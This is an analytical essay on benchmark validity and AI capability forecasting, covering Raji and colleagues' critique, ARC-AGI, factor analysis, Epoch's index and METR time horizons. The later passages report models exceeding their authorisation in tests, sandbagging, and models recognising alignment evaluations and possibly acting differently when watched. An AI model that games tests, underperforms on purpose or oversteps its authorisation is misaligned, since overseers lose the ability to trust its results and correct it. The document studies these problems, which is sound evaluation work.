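Raji and colleagues did not ask for any of this. They wrote that the answer to the museum's problem is "not to add more rooms", and that researchers should use benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks. To study broader abilities, they recommended other methods:

- A *test suite* covers the different types of test item systematically, whereas an ordinary benchmark contains them in whatever proportions the source data happened to have.
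- An *audit* compares results across groups. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis systems found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, which the overall scores had hidden.
- *Adversarial testing* looks for pairs of nearly identical items where the system gets one right and the other wrong.
- *Error analysis* means reading through the mistakes for a pattern. A system that judges whether reviews are favourable may turn out to stumble on sarcasm.
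- *Ablation* removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes.

They explain the idea through the original meaning of "benchmark", a mark on a building that surveyors use to position their equipment. Surveyors want to know the shape of the land, not who has walked furthest along a trail. The authors recommend methods that give detailed results, and they count it as an advantage that these results are hard to turn into a ranking.

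Much of the work on improving benchmarks is compatible with the 2021 paper's advice. Bean and colleagues also recommend error analysis, precise definitions and separate scores for separate skills. They apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and conclude that it is a generally valid test of school maths, but that interpreting the score as a measure of "logical reasoning" needs more justification. "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues for limiting claims in this way.

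Freiesleben's network is harder to reconcile with the advice, because it does add tasks. However, Raji and colleagues also wrote that they would expect the tasks in a legitimate test of a general ability to be chosen systematically or "with reference to specific theories of the cognitive abilities ...". A network would meet that demand, so they could no longer call the choice of tasks arbitrary, though they could still object that world knowledge is open-ended.

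Their alternatives have limits too. A test suite, like a benchmark, is a finite dataset that somebody designed. Outsiders cannot remove parts from a model that a company offers only through its own interface. Some people also need an overall verdict. Eriksson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a regulator can't make that decision from a list of errors alone.

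### Underclaiming

Samuel Bowman, who helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, raised the opposite worry in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He argued that researchers who report how language systems fail can also mislead people, by making the systems sound weaker than they are. Raji and colleagues thank Bowman for comments on their drafts, and Bowman lists Raji among the people whose conversations helped develop the ideas in his paper.

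Construct validity is also a concern for low scores, which need as much interpretation as high ones. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult, so a model may solve the problem but still be marked wrong. Complicated instructions can lower weaker models' scores the most. Developers can also program a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A critic who treats a failed test as proof that a model cannot reason is therefore drawing an unsupported conclusion, as is a company that treats a passed test as proof that it can.

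Bender has a partial answer. Her claim that language models do not reason is about how they work, so it does not depend on low scores. But if high scores cannot be evidence against the claim, she needs to say what evidence could be.

The methods that Raji and colleagues recommend require similar care. Adversarial testers look for items that a system gets wrong, so their failure rate does not measure how often an ordinary user would see the system fail.

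## What the argument implies for forecasts of AGI and AI risk

Someone who forecasts AGI, or danger from AI, on the basis of benchmark scores makes four inferences:

1. *Score to ability.* Models scored 20% on a reasoning test two years ago and score 80% now, so they have become better at reasoning.
2. *Past trend to future trend.* They will keep improving at this rate.
3. *Ability to real-world effect.* Models that reason so well will be able to do the work of scientists.
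4. *Effect to risk.* Automated science will produce dangers that people cannot control.

The 2021 argument applies directly to inferring ability from test scores. Raji and colleagues also touch on real-world effects, quoting Wagstaff's remark that "legions" of researchers had pursued better iris and mushroom classifiers without any apparent impact on botany or mycology. The argument has little bearing on whether trends will continue. The harms they discuss come from flawed systems, such as face recognition that fails on minority groups, not from very capable ones.

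A forecaster can therefore accept the weak conclusion, that existing scores don't establish general ability, and still expect AGI soon because of other evidence. Without the benchmark evidence, a forecaster would have a wider range of plausible dates, including early ones, so the argument doesn't favour a late date.

### The shape of a score curve

Even a valid test can mislead people about the pace of progress. In a standard model of testing, a system with ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

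$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Suppose five successive models have abilities of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so that each improves on the last by the same amount. They take two tests:

| Ability | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on an easier test (*d* = 0) | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
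| Score on a harder test (*d* = 3) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% |

Ability rose steadily throughout, but someone who saw only the easier test would report a leap in the middle and then a slowdown. On the harder test, scores barely change for three models and then rise sharply.

To say whether AI progress is speeding up, one needs a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no such scale. The formula doesn't provide one, because its units are equal only in their effect on the odds. Two equal steps in the odds may differ greatly in how useful they are or how hard they were to achieve.

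### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In spring 2025, a forum post argued that no trend led to AGI, citing several generations of models with scores at or near zero. That May, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

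In the formula above, going from 3% to 95.8% takes about 6.6 units of ability, and this gain took 18 months. If ability had been rising at the same rate before that, the expected score in November 2023 would have been about 0.004%. A model at that level would almost always score zero on a test with a few hundred puzzles. The row of zeros was compatible with either steady progress or no progress at all.

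The post conceded that even a perfect score would not show that a system was AGI, and this is still true now that the scores are high. If the puzzles are a minimum requirement for general intelligence, then failing them shows that a system isn't generally intelligent, but not how soon a later system will pass.

Models caught up even faster on the next version. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that humans could solve all of it, while leading models scored under 1%. Six months later, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*. But the result depends heavily on the test setup. According to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one.

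### Do many tests measure one ability?

Every test has quirks, so forecasters often combine several. This works best if the tests have something in common, which researchers check with factor analysis, a method from the study of human intelligence. They start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and put all the tests on a common scale. Then they suppose that each model *j* has a hidden number *g<sub>j</sub>* that affects its score on every test *i*:

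$$x_{ij} = \lambda_i g_j + e_{ij}.$$

The loading, *λ<sub>i</sub>*, is how strongly test *i* depends on the hidden number, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is everything else that affected the score. If the model is right, two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A program finds the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations in the table, adding more hidden numbers if one isn't enough. Researchers then name each hidden number, or factor, based on which tests have high loadings on it.

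Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks, which include detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks about looking up items in a list, but only 0.11 between judging sentences about sport and working out who is lying. A single factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac had found a similar factor in 2024 and called it "Artificial General Ability".

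Kearns argues that this factor is mainly a proxy for model size. Kearns's statistical model takes size into account and relates ability to score with an S-shaped curve, like the one above, instead of a straight line. In that model, three large factors replace the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They roughly cover simple lookup and parsing, judgements about meaning, and tasks with many steps.

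The evidence for the size explanation is weaker than it looks. Kearns got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) with the S-shaped curve alone, without information about size. So the single factor seems to have dominated largely because the original analysis fitted straight lines to curved data. Size explained slightly less than half of the variation in that factor, and after Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the tasks still had an average correlation of 0.48. The three new factors can also correlate with each other, so something general may underlie them. For 12 of the 19 tasks, Kearns's model predicted scores on the left-out task better than a rival method did, but the difference in average error could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64).

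Whatever the common factor is, it is evidence against the strong conclusion that no dataset could measure a general ability. If a model's score on sarcasm helps predict its score on logic puzzles, the sarcasm test provides information about more than sarcasm. This differs from Grover's museum, where a visitor learns nothing about the Tall Hall from seeing the carrots.

But a common factor need not be a general ability. Cars from 2020 are faster, safer and quieter than cars from 1970. A factor analysis of cars from all years would find a strong "general car quality" factor, even though a faster engine doesn't make the cabin quieter. Language models may be similar, because developers increase size, data and training together and tend to aim for the same popular tests. If that explains the common factor, the factor will predict scores on new benchmarks of the usual kind but may fail to predict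 performance on work that no developer has trained a model to do. All 19 of Kearns's tasks are also multiple-choice, so part of the common factor could be skill at that format.

### Epoch's index and METR's time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a common factor underlies scores on different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, fits S-shaped curves to scores from many benchmarks together, which gives each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the older tests are now saturated. The units are arbitrary, and the scale is set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

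The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the top score on the index has since risen by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164.

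A single overall score can hide differences between subjects. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but 164 on the software ones, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. On a rival index, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra only ties with OpenAI's previous model and is five points behind Fable 5.1. The choice of benchmarks can therefore decide which model comes first. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent top models are about six points wide, equivalent to five months of progress. Its index is good evidence that the models of 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4 on this kind of test, but it can't reliably rank models with similar scores.

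METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model would succeed at about half of METR's tasks of that length, not that it can replace an employee for 12 hours.

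The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the METR graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes how people use it. Many who share the graph take it to show that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, but the graph doesn't measure such effects.

The time horizon is also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold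 increases. A trend can appear to speed up simply because models are passing through the range where difficulty rises slowly.

The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the successful human attempts and estimates the time for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time, which forecasters mostly rely on, never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

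Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon agree to some extent. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. This agreement is evidence that they measure something in common (convergent validity), although both favour tasks whose results are easy to check.

### Extending the trend

A valid measure can still give a bad forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would have measured for an AI model by the end of the year. The record was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra guessed 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative.

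Measurement was a problem here too. Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated METR's tasks, so the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, from barely above the previous record to past the top of Cotra's range for December. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but were getting harder to measure.

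A trend can also end because money, chips or data run short. No study of a test's validity could reveal that in advance.

### From ability to effects

Programming is a good place to look for real-world effects, because models do so well on software benchmarks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A likelier explanation than poor coding ability is that people still have to decide what to build, check it and find users for it, and faster coding does little to speed up that work.

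Forecasts of biological risk often assume that AI can help amateurs do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and models have improved a great deal since then. Unlike a biology quiz, though, the trial directly measured whether AI helps novices do laboratory work.

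Epoch AI has tried something similar with office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the organisation's standard for employees. The tasks came from only one employer, but the results show that a model can lead the index and still fall short of an employer's standard.

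Other evidence comes from achievements that need no benchmark. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). Decades of work had lowered the known figure from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. The model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had found. The proof is also valuable in itself, so nobody needs to ask what wider set of problems this one represents.

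In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later, Retraction Watch reported that month. The model had received about 4,000 problems, Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it made headway on roughly 9% of them. This is a major achievement because the problems were unsolved, though the same percentage would be a very poor mark on an exam.

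These results show that AI can do original mathematics, but mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check the answer. METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based the first judgement mainly on one task, a speed contest in training a small language model, and on information from Anthropic, the model's developer.

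### Tests that models recognise

Risk depends on how AI systems behave as well as on what they can do, so safety researchers also test behaviour. For example, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

A score of zero failures is hard to interpret, partly because a limited number of trials can miss rare failures. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day for a system that handles a million daily tasks.

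The 2021 paper did not consider the validity problem that arises when models suspect they are being tested. Image classifiers from the ImageNet years could not recognize that a picture came from a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test can behave differently, so its results may not show how it acts the rest of the time, which is what the tester wants to know.

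A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. But testers can't tell from the result whether it does, and adding more items of the same recognisable kind wouldn't help. They need evidence from outside the test, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

This problem also tends to make models look safer than they are. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual, and one that recognises a test of dangerous abilities may do worse than it could.
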